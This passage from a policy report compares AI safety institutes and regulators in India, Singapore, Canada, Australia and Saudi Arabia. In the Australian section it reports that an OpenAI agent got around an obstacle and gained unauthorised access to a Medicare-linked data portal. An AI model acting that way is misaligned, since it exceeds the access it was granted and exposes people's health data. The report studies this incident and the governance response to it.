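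Some questions about AI will remain even when the Board has its full powers. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer might argue that it can train a model on anything they post. The drafters listed the scope of this exemption among the issues needing further study. They wanted the Board in the governance group, where it could have explained which cases are hard to decide under the current wording. As with France's CNIL, though, staying outside may help protect the Board's independence.

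The financial regulators are a more serious omission. The guidelines' seven principles, such as "people first" and "innovation over restraint", come from a committee the RBI set up to study AI in finance. The RBI can also make banks obey. In December 2020 it stopped HDFC Bank, one of India's largest, from launching new digital services after the bank's systems failed repeatedly. In 2025 SEBI made the firms it regulates responsible for the results of the AI tools they use.

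Neither regulator needs the group's permission to act, and the secretary for economic affairs, who works in the finance ministry, can pass messages to both. But in the case of the cloned voices, the RBI would hear about the problem second-hand and have no part in choosing the response, and it might reasonably prefer a response of its own.

### Deepfakes as a test of the design

The drafters called harmful deepfakes "a growing menace" that required immediate action. They recommended that experts from government, industry and universities develop standards for proving where a picture or recording comes from. The governance group, with help from the expert committee, would review the law and send MeitY its recommended changes.

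In February 2026, two months before the group was set up, MeitY amended its rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act. Platforms must now label realistic AI-generated content and remove illegal material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. A platform that ignores these duties can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

If a fake video shows the finance minister recommending a fraudulent investment, the government can order the platform to remove it, the police can look for whoever made it, and SEBI can warn investors. A detector from one of the institute's projects might help show that the video is fake. None of these steps requires a meeting of the governance group or the expert committee.

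The group would be more useful for problems that no single authority can solve. Fraudsters can strip out a label or make the video with a downloaded model that never added one. Telephone companies, banks and platforms each see part of the fraud, and their regulators could agree on what information the companies should share. The three-hour limit also encourages platforms to delete content before checking it, which can silence satire and legitimate criticism. A body with a wider membership might have weighed that risk before MeitY set the deadline. The present group is poorly placed to do this because neither the home ministry nor any of the regulators belongs to it.

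Even after the new rules, Vaishnaw again described deepfakes as a danger to society in October and made them a focus of the planned consultation, as IANS reported in *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

### Who can compel a company

MeitY runs or convenes the group, the expert committee and the institute. None of the three can compel a company to do anything, but MeitY can order platforms to remove content. It can also block a service on grounds such as national security or public order, as it did with TikTok in 2020. If a foreign chatbot helped people break into Indian hospital networks, MeitY could probably cut off access to it faster than the European Commission could finish a case.

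Blocking is a crude remedy, however, because it cuts off every user of the chatbot and does not reach downloaded copies of the model. It also does not give the institute's testers a right to examine the model beforehand or require the developer to correct the fault. The rules for platforms may not help either. The drafters admitted that the Information Technology Act of 2000 does not make clear how its categories apply to systems that generate their own content.

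Supporters of the Indian approach argue that a general AI law could lock in the wrong rules while the technology is still changing. Amlan Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead authors, told DW that the approach was "balanced, agile and flexible". Regulators also know their own sectors better than a new AI agency would. South Korea's experience suggests that passing a law does not guarantee strong enforcement.

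The drafters also hoped that technology could help with enforcement through what they call a "techno-legal" approach, in which software applies a legal rule automatically. Their main example is a system first used in finance, which releases a person's data only with a digital token that records their consent. A similar system could control which personal data developers use for training. If a person refused consent, the developer would not receive their data, so nobody would have to order the developer to respect the refusal. The drafters acknowledged that such methods can make a model perform worse and have little effect on what people do with it after training.

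Voluntary coordination can miss some AI incidents. The guidelines propose a national database of harm caused by AI, which would draw on smaller databases kept by regulators. Companies could report in confidence without fear of a penalty, and policymakers would look for patterns. This is a good way to learn about honest mistakes, but a company that expects lawsuits or bad publicity has little reason to report, even if the government promises not to fine it.

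India already has stricter reporting rules for cybersecurity. Since 2022, organisations have had six hours to report many kinds of incident, including attacks on AI systems, to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. A hospital must report it if a criminal tampers with its diagnostic software, but the rule does not apply if the software misses tumours because its developer trained it badly. The government could extend mandatory reporting to serious failures of this kind and keep the voluntary database for near misses.

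The government has since moved towards the critics' position. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said it was time to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026), and promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. He still wanted industry to take main responsibility for the risks, and said legislation alone could not govern AI.

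A law that dealt only with deepfakes would leave the institute dependent on developers' goodwill. To end that dependence, the government would have to propose letting the institute test models, or at least requiring developers to answer its questions. The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

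## Singapore: an institute at a university and one agency for AI and personal data

Singapore's AI safety institute is at a single university, Nanyang Technological University (NTU), unlike India's, which is spread across many. A centre for privacy research at NTU took on the additional title of safety institute in 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) handles the government's share of the work. It promotes the technology and media industries, writes guidance on AI and enforces the law on personal data.

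### A privacy centre takes on AI safety

NTU's Digital Trust Centre opened in November 2022 to study what Singapore calls trust technologies. Some of these let organisations analyse data together without revealing the personal details in it. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* also includes tools that verify how an AI system performs, so the centre's field of study covered AI from the start.

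On 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, IMDA designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The government did not need a new law, building or director. The institute's legal basis is no firmer than that designation, so IMDA could presumably give the title to another body.

IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds public research, gave the centre S$50 million (about US$39 million) over five years from October 2022, before it became Singapore's AI safety institute. This is slightly less per year than the American centre receives, and it must also cover research grants, engineering help for companies and training for new specialists. Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* gives no separate figure for AI safety. The grant runs out in autumn 2027, so the institute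 will soon have to ask the same two funders for more.

IMDA also has a large influence on what the institute studies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* calls IMDA the "overall government agency" for the institute, responsible for baseline policy and for dealings with institutes abroad. The university centre works with IMDA on technical matters. There is no sign of a committee of ministries like Japan's. The researchers can presumably choose their methods, but IMDA pays part of their grant and sets the policy their research is meant to inform.

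Much of their work concerns AI in everyday use. They test whether safeguards hold up in different languages and whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. They also study emotional dependence on chatbots and what happens when people let AI think for them.

This choice fits the government's strategy. In his February 2026 budget speech, published by Singapore Budget as *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's advantage lay in using AI well and quickly, not in building the largest models. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, made a similar point by comparing AI to aviation in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). She said that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but could not run a busy airport without caring how manufacturers build planes and airlines maintain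 them.

### What IMDA joins and what it leaves apart

Since 2016 IMDA has also been the Personal Data Protection Commission, and its chief executive has served as the commissioner. The commission enforces the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012. It can order a company to stop using data or to destroy it, and can fine the company up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

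IMDA's guidance on AI is voluntary. It includes a framework for generative AI from 2024 and one for AI agents from January 2026. Having one agency cover both AI and personal data helps companies that need clear answers. For example, a shop that plans to train a chatbot on old customer messages needs to know whether it must get those customers' consent. In 2024 IMDA's Personal Data Protection Commission published guidelines on personal data in AI systems, which explain when a company can rely on an exception to the consent rule. Because the same agency writes the AI guidance, it should be able to keep the two consistent.

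Several other tasks remain outside IMDA:

| Task | Who does it | Binding orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and joint tests with other institutes | Safety institute at NTU | No |
| General AI guidance and testing tools | IMDA | No, the guidance is voluntary |
| Personal data that companies hold | Data protection commission, within IMDA | Yes |
| Security of critical computer systems | Cyber Security Agency | Yes, to the systems' owners |
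| AI in banks and insurers | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Yes, under financial law |
| AI in healthcare | Health ministry and Health Sciences Authority | Yes, under health law |

The table leaves out the government's own data because the Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to public agencies, which follow separate rules under the Public Sector (Governance) Act. If a government AI tool exposed a citizen's housing file, the commission could not fine the ministry responsible. This gap is considerable because more than 73,000 public officers use the government's AI assistant, Pair, every month, according to the Singapore government's May strategy update (2026).

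Nobody in Singapore has a general power over AI models. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that the country has no AI-specific legislation. In *Assurance as Infrastructure*, Lim, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, argues that Singapore can manage with testing and its existing laws on data, cybersecurity and online safety. Lim points out that parliament has passed narrow laws within weeks when a gap became urgent, as it did with election deepfakes. That speed is an advantage over the EU, but it helps most with harms that politicians can already see, and a dangerous ability in a new model may not be visible to anyone outside the company that built it.

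Once the company concluded that the chatbot's leak was serious enough to report, it would have three days to tell the commission, which could investigate and fine the company. If the institute found that the chatbot also helped people attack hospital networks, it would tell IMDA, and the Cyber Security Agency could make hospitals protect themselves. But no AI law lets IMDA demand the model for testing or make the developer withdraw it.

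The government may yet change this. In its strategy update, it promises to assess whether Singapore needs a general AI law. In September, Teo said AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

The university, the agency and companies work together on Singapore's testing tools. IMDA launched the first, AI Verify, in 2022. It gives companies standard tests for checking an AI system against ethical principles. JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that AI Verify is mapped to the American risk framework from NIST and to an international standard, which should save exporters some duplicate work. In 2023 the government set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop such tools with companies. It had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026.

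The foundation's Project Moonshot is a free, open-source tool for testing large language models and the applications that companies build on them. It combines red teaming with benchmarks, which test every model on the same questions. The safety institute used Moonshot in the international network's joint tests of AI agents in several languages.

Such tests need the same question in each language, but a literal translation may lose the insult or local reference that made it a good test. Singapore's institute worked on this problem with Japan's. Testers then need to grade thousands of answers, and usually have another language model do it. If that model grades English answers more strictly than Malay ones, the scores are not comparable. Singapore's institute studied this problem with Canada's. It also worked with South Korea's institute to examine whether agents leak data while doing ordinary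 office tasks.

Companies take part through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where independent firms test applications that a business already uses or plans to use. By May 2026 they had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. IMDA used the lessons in its Starter Kit for testing applications based on language models, which it finalised in 2026. The draft covered four common faults: invented answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to mislead. Singapore is also helping to write what would be the first global standard for testing generative AI.

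Research at the institute therefore reaches practical use less directly than one might expect of a university institute. The agency and the foundation built the tools, the institute used one of them with its partners abroad, and much of the practical advice came from tests of companies' products. According to the strategy update, the lessons in the Starter Kit came from the sandbox, but the update does not specify which of them, if any, began at NTU.

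The sandbox is also small. Its thirty tested applications are a useful sample, but Teo wants to help 10,000 local businesses build AI into their work over three years, a plan she announced in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, and most of those businesses will never take part in the sandbox. Teo accepts that the present tools have shortcomings but considers it more pragmatic to start with them than to wait. She also thinks it unreasonable to expect users to check safety for themselves, much as a family buying a sofa from IKEA relies on the shop's tests. IMDA could act on that view by making the Starter Kit's tests a condition of its grants for AI products.

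### The National AI Council and its missions

Wong announced the National AI Council in the same budget speech. He chairs it himself and is also the finance minister. Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (2026) names six other members, who between them hold the portfolios for:

- trade and industry
- health
- digital development and information
- manpower
- national development
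- transport

The council is made up of ministers. It is smaller than Japan's and has no outside experts, although the government promised to draw on expertise from business. The defence and home affairs ministries are not represented.

The council's tasks are to set the direction of the national AI strategy, commission "AI Missions", and "unlock regulations and resources" so that companies can use AI sooner. The missions cover advanced manufacturing, connectivity (ports, airports and transport), finance and healthcare. These sectors produced around 40 per cent of Singapore's economic output in 2025. Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* that nine missions were planned.

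AI safety is neither one of the four subjects nor one of the council's listed tasks. *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet from Teo's ministry, MDDI, puts safety testing under a separate heading, "Trusted Environment". The council's only stated task concerning regulation is to loosen it where it slows companies down, though Wong promised clear rules for safe use when he announced the council, and companies are to test new products in controlled settings.

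Safety has since become a goal in one of the sectors, finance. In November 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong presented three missions for the sector, one of which is to make transactions by AI agents safe (Low, 2026, *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*). An agent that can pay bills can also pay the wrong person, or be tricked by a fraudster into giving away account details. The institute's work on leaks by agents would be directly useful for this mission. Gan said researchers and public agencies would take part, which could include the institute, but Low does not mention it.

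Another finance mission is to fight financial crime. Stolen money can pass through several banks within minutes, and Gan wants to connect information across the financial system so that the whole chain of transfers is visible. This may well require sharing more customer data. If the council decides that privacy rules are hindering the mission, the data protection commission would have to argue its case through Teo, whose ministry oversees IMDA and who also wants the missions to succeed.

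### What a university can offer

Hiring is easier at a university, which can employ foreign researchers and doctoral students without fitting them into civil-service grades, a problem for the institutes in Japan and Germany. The Digital Trust Centre aims to train 100 specialists, some of whom may later work for IMDA or for the firms that test applications. Competition for staff is still strong because Google DeepMind and Microsoft's research arm both have bases in Singapore.

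Academics also expect to publish, and other scientists can check their methods. A minister would find it awkward to suppress a paper that a professor had submitted to a journal. The institute's dependence on IMDA weakens this protection. A researcher whose results embarrassed the agency would still have a job at NTU, but might worry about losing the next grant.

The main drawback of placing the institute at a university is that some tests require classified information, which a government will not keep on a campus with thousands of students. France solved this by making its cybersecurity agency a member of INESIA. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency is capable and has published guidance on securing AI agents, but it is not one of the two bodies that make up the safety institute.

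Being at a university also keeps the institute at some distance from negotiations with developers. IMDA made the agreement with Microsoft in June 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). Lee's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reports that it includes work on how to test frontier models. Teo's ministry signed the agreement with Anthropic in October. That agreement provides for technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models, and CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) reports that it also covers incident response.

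Neither agreement seems to give Singapore the priority access to unreleased models that the British institute has. Anthropic's head of policy for the region said that Singapore gets no such access, according to Koh (2026) in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Singapore's institute can still test how released models behave in Malay or Tamil.

Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency write software with Anthropic's coding tool. Because the state is both an investor and a customer, a university may be better placed than a ministry to publish bad news about the company.

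The government has sought some of the information it lacks from abroad. Wong has called for an independent global body to govern AI. In late October he suggested that interested countries and organisations start with a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026).

### Can one agency promote an industry and police it?

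IMDA runs a platform where small businesses can find approved digital products, many with grant support. About 30 per cent of these products now use AI. Teo told parliament about a durian seller whose peak sales rose by 30 per cent after a chatbot began answering customers' questions.

If a similar stall bought a chatbot from IMDA's list and the chatbot revealed other customers' addresses, the data protection commission would have to investigate a product that its own agency had approved and perhaps helped to pay for. A large fine would protect customers, but it would also draw attention to IMDA's mistake and might discourage other small businesses from using AI.

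One safeguard is that companies can appeal against the commission's decisions, in some cases as far as the High Court, though an appeal is of little use if the commission never opens a case. The commission has also been willing to punish organisations close to the state. After hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients in 2018, it fined the public hospital group SingHealth and its technology provider a total of S$1 million. The fines are good evidence that the commission will act even when this embarrasses other parts of government. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat IMDA's own programmes, because IMDA had not been promoting the hospital group's computer system.

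European law avoids the problem by requiring data protection authorities to be completely independent, but a company may then get different answers from its AI regulator and its data regulator. Saudi Arabia has gone further than Singapore and made a single authority responsible for both AI and data.

Singapore could keep the joint guidance but separate enforcement decisions. A commissioner with a fixed term and a separate budget, who did not also run IMDA, could use the agency's engineers without being responsible for its sales figures. Until then, the simplest precaution would be to send any case about a product on IMDA's list to an outside investigator.

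## Canada and Australia: institutes inside industry departments

Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes each belong to a department whose job is to help companies grow. Singapore has a similar overlap in its data protection agency, which enforces personal data law and also promotes the technology industry. Neither the Canadian nor the Australian institute can give a company orders. In November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a government health portal, the Australian government promised a separate regulator with that power.

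### Canada's small office and its research partners

Canada founded its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It is part of the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, where a dedicated office handles policy and relations with institutes abroad. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in parliament, describes two research streams that choose their projects differently.

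In the first stream, researchers propose the subjects. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which has helped run the country's AI strategy since 2017, manages the grants. It received C$27 million, more than half of the safety institute's original budget. CIFAR steers the stream with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. In June 2025 the stream funded ten high-risk ideas on subjects such as misinformation. Two longer projects followed in November, one on AI-generated material in court cases and the other on language models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly.

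In the second stream, the government picks the subjects and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, leads the work. Thirteen projects had started when the department wrote the briefing, including ones on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of AI agents. If a minister wants to know whether an agent can safely handle tax files, the Council can study the question under this stream.

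The first stream gives researchers some distance from the minister, and both streams let a small office draw on expertise it could not afford to employ. But grants are a slow way to learn about a model that is about to be released. The institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses. It also takes part in the international network's joint tests, where it covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

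Canada also relies on Britain. In *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), a statement of 13 October from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the two governments promise regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and say they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They plan to share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This could allow Canada to learn about dangers in models that its own institute has not tested.

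In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute's work, including "transparent evaluations of AI models". The promise is part of the AI for All strategy, which the department published as *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy sets aside the same amount to help artists and other creators use AI.

### What the institute did after Tumbler Ridge

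On 10 February 2026 an attacker shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT because of worrying conversations but had not told the police. The attacker had then opened a second account.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. On 10 April he said the AI safety institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. But on 30 April Lethbridge News Now (2026) reported that the institute was still working with the company to get access. OpenAI may have agreed in principle to give access without yet providing it, or the minister may have announced it too early.

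The case shows what a host department can do for an institute. A minister gave it an urgent job within weeks and intended to use the result. Solomon said the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". That order is sensible, but because the institute could not compel OpenAI to produce its documents, it also lets a company postpone regulation by handing them over slowly.

### Carney's council of outsiders

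Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. It will advise the government on how the AI for All strategy should develop, according to *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Its subjects include faster AI adoption, safer AI, and support for "national champions" and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, supports the council.

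Most of the 13 members come from outside government. Nichols (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, gives their backgrounds. They include:

- the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and governance
- Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila
- the investors Ajay Agrawal and Jordan Jacobs
- John Graham, who runs CPP Investments, the manager of the national pension fund
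- Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser

Two members hold public office. Patrick Pichette heads the government's new Digital Transformation Agency, and Thomas Pitfield is a senator.

Such a group can coordinate people whom ministers do not control. Graham and the two investors could talk with founders about why promising Canadian companies sell to foreign buyers, and fund a solution. Bengio and Hadfield can warn the prime minister about a risk without going through the industry department. Pichette can act on the council's advice in his own agency.

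But the council cannot make departments work together because its members, unlike the ministers on Singapore's council, cannot commit ministries to action. Ministers and departments remain responsible for every decision, so the council is closer to Britain's former AI Council. If it recommended requiring AI companies to tell the police about users who seem likely to kill someone, Solomon would have to agree on the details with the ministers for justice and public safety. Privacy law would also limit what a company may disclose. If the ministers disagreed, the council could complain to Carney, but only the cabinet could settle the matter.

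The council's link with the institute is indirect. The institute has no representative on the council, but Pisano's organisation, which Bengio founded, helps CIFAR steer the institute's research. Pisano and Bengio may therefore know about a worrying result before most ministers do. However, the council's mandate does not require the institute to send it findings or the council to discuss them.

Members also have their own interests. For example, Jacobs's investment firm, Radical Ventures, was an early backer of Cohere, so he knows the company well but would not be a neutral judge of a critical test of its models.

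### Three years to investigate ChatGPT

Canada's data protection authority is the Privacy Commissioner, currently Philippe Dufresne. His office announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, and he presented the findings on 6 May 2026 with his counterparts from Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The case concerned the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*.

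The four regulators concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. They found that the company had collected far too much personal information, which could include people's health conditions, political views and details about children. It had not obtained valid consent, and many users did not know that their conversations were used as training data. OpenAI had also done too little to warn people about false answers, and some people had no easy way to see, correct or delete what ChatGPT held about them.

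The regulators applied different laws and reached different conclusions. Dufresne called the federal complaint "conditionally resolved" because OpenAI had changed its practices and promised further changes. British Columbia and Alberta left their complaints unresolved because their consent rules do not allow models built on this kind of scraped data. Quebec considered some issues conditionally resolved, but not consent.

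OpenAI had already retired the models in question. For newer ones, it uses a filter that detects and masks names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. It also promised to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that the company may review their chats and train on them. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has kept all its promises.

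The result depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. The federal law that Dufresne applied allows the commissioner to demand evidence and publish findings, but not to order a company to change its practices or fine it for collecting too much data. If a company ignores his recommendations, he has to go to the Federal Court. Quebec's regulator can impose fines. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), Dufresne used the case to argue for more modern privacy laws, which the government has promised in its AI strategy.

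The other weakness is slowness. South Korea's data protection commission took three months to change how DeepSeek handled personal data. The Canadian case covered more ground and involved four regulators, but it took three years, which is longer than the useful life of many models. By the time the regulators ruled on the early versions of ChatGPT, millions of people had used them.

The safety institute did not exist for the first nineteen months of the investigation. It could help with the next stage, in which the regulator needs to know whether the filter works. Its testers could try to extract private details from a newer model and compare the results with OpenAI's quarterly reports, which would give the commissioner evidence from outside the company.

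### Australia's institute and its first months

Australia announced its institute in November 2025, two years after Britain and the United States. It replaced an expert advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory rules for AI.

In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, ministers Ayres and Charlton gave the institute a broad role. They wanted it to work across government, advise where laws might need updating and "coordinate timely and consistent action to protect Australians". They also promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like a regulator's job.

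The role turned out to be more modest. In the July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton described the institute as a central source of expertise that works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". Existing agencies would deal with AI under their own laws, for example when it is part of a medical device or affects workplace safety. The institute coordinates by sharing information and expertise that help these agencies understand the risks.

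Australia's institute has a small budget. The government gave it A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million in the first, as Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget*. The average is about A$7.5 million a year, compared with A$120 million for the British institute.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, runs the institute. Paul Salmon, a safety scientist, was due to join her in July to lead research, and some of their colleagues used to work at the British institute or Google DeepMind. Charlton did not say how many people the institute employs. He said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month, but he did not name the models or report the results.

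Charlton described two research projects in more detail. With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, the institute is studying what happens when many companies' AI agents interact. He compared this to traffic, where jams form even if every driver obeys the rules. One agent can also pass a malicious instruction to the next, and perhaps no single company sees the whole chain. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads the other project, which is about how people can supervise and check very capable systems. Charlton expected its results later in 2026.

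The institute's closest Australian partner is the National AI Centre, which belongs to the same industry department and helps businesses adopt AI. If the institute found that a common type of AI agent leaks customers' details, the centre could change its advice within days.

Its links with the privacy and online safety regulators are less clear. Ayres and Charlton promised direct work with regulators but named none, and Charlton's speech mentioned online safety only as one of several fields. Both regulators would be useful partners:

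- The eSafety Commissioner can order platforms to remove harmful content. In October 2025 she demanded that four providers of companion chatbots explain how they protect children.
- The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces privacy law. It can investigate a company and order changes, but has to ask a court for the largest penalties.

The institute could show the eSafety Commissioner how easily a child's prompts can get past a chatbot's safeguards, but she would still have to determine whether the company had broken a rule.

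### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. News of this reached the government about three months later, in a general inbox, according to Chetan Arora of Monash University in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review in September.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a law on frontier AI. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The review also asked the government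 to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

Arora calls the plan a good first step but thinks it deals with only half the problem. In his account, the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when it met an obstacle, so it looked for a way around. He wants companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent that is denied access should stop and report back. The institute could help by testing whether agents do stop.

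Parliament will have to decide how the new regulator affects the institute's role. If the institute carries out the compulsory evaluations, Australia can keep its few specialists together, but developers may become less open, a risk also raised in the British debate. If private firms do the testing, the institute could set the methods and check a sample of the results. That would suit its size better, provided the firms did not depend on the developers for most of their income.

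### Does an industry department weaken safety work?

Critics of this arrangement can point to the departments' goals. Canada wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists support for "Canadian AI champions" among the aims of Solomon, who is also the minister responsible for the institute. In the strategy, the government also promises to act as an anchor customer for such companies. If the institute found that Cohere's models were easy to hijack, its report could hurt a company that Solomon is trying to promote. Without falsifying anything, officials could choose another subject or delay publication until Cohere had signed its next contract.

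Critics also point to the Australian institute's budget. Senator David Pocock complained to Ayres, the industry minister, that the institute received far less than its foreign counterparts. Ayres replied that he had no doubts about the department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice", and that Britain and Canada also kept their institutes inside departments. The comparison with Britain is weaker now that responsibility for its institute has moved to the prime minister's office.

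However, a small budget does not prove that the host department is to blame. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the independent MP Kate Chaney made a business case for spending up to A$100 million a year, arguing that Australia could become a leader in a growing AI safety industry. An industry minister may find this argument easier to defend to the treasury than a warning about a disaster that has not happened.

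The main argument for placing an institute in an industry department is that the department makes many of the relevant decisions. The Canadian department is responsible for the federal privacy law that applies to companies. If the institute's researchers learn that models memorise medical records, they can tell the officials who are drafting the new law. In Australia, the people who advise businesses on AI work in the same department as the institute. An independent institute would have to persuade both groups from outside, and they could easily ignore it.

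Ministers also say that safety and growth support each other. Charlton called a lack of trust the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI, and the Canadian strategy contains almost the same argument. The ministers are right about faults that customers notice. A shop will stop using a chatbot that insults people, so a department that wants more shops to use chatbots has good reason to find such faults early.

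The argument is less convincing for the dangers that safety institutes were founded to study. A shop loses nothing if its chatbot could help a stranger attack a hospital network or grow a dangerous virus. Publishing evidence of such a risk might slow adoption for a while. A department judged by how many businesses use AI therefore has the least reason to look for the most serious risks, and its institute most needs protection when studying them.

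The two incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian institute's place in Solomon's department gave it an urgent task and a minister waiting for the answer. In the Medicare case, the choice of host made little difference. A more independent Australian institute would not have heard about the breach any sooner, because OpenAI had no clear duty to report it.

Both governments could limit the minister's discretion while keeping their institutes close to policy, by letting the institute publish its results after a fixed period and requiring it to send serious findings to a body outside the department. Australia's planned regulator could be that body if the law makes it independent of the industry minister. Canada's Privacy Commissioner could receive findings about personal data, but findings about cyberattacks would still go first to the industry department,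 which wants Cohere to succeed.

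## Saudi Arabia and Brazil: AI governance built around a data authority

Saudi Arabia's data authority is also in charge of AI policy. Brazil's government wants its data protection authority to lead a group of AI regulators, but the bill that would set this up was still stalled in Congress in late November 2026. Canada and Australia, by contrast, run their AI safety institutes from industry departments and keep their data protection authorities separate.

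Saudi Arabia's data authority runs government databases and promotes the AI industry, while Brazil's is a regulator. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but neither belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

### The Saudi authority and its chairman

King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) on 30 August 2019. His order, translated in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), put SDAIA directly under the prime minister and made the deputy prime minister chairman of its board. At the time, the king was also prime minister and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was his deputy. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) names the crown prince as chairman. He became prime minister in 2022 and remained chairman, so he now leads SDAIA's board and is also the official to whom SDAIA reports.

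The first board had eight other members. Five were the ministers of the interior, commerce and investment, finance, communications, and the economy. The other three were the national security adviser and the heads of general intelligence and state security. Four of the eight dealt with security, and none represented health or education, although Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence (NSDAI)* lists both among the strategy's five priority sectors. The board is this system's closest equivalent to a national AI council of ministers and officials.

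SDAIA began with three offices. The National Data Management Office writes the rules for data, and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence works on research and training. The National Information Center is much older than SDAIA and used to belong to the interior ministry. It runs an analytics and AI platform for the whole government, according to an OECD profile.

### Four jobs in one organisation

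SDAIA's first job is to make policy. It wrote the national strategy, which aims to make Saudi Arabia one of the world's top 15 countries in AI by 2030, and it publishes principles for the ethical use of AI.

SDAIA also runs much of the Saudi government's technology, including a government cloud and Tawakkalna, an app that began as a pandemic permit and now holds people's official documents. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) calls it the sole entity responsible for national data.

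To promote AI, SDAIA trains specialists, hosts an international summit and has built ALLaM, a language model for Arabic. Humain, a state-owned AI company that the crown prince also chairs, took over ALLaM in 2025.

SDAIA's fourth job is to supervise compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law of 2021, which companies have had to follow in full since September 2024. An organisation that discovers a serious leak has 72 hours to report it to SDAIA. Fines go up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million) and can double for a repeat offence.

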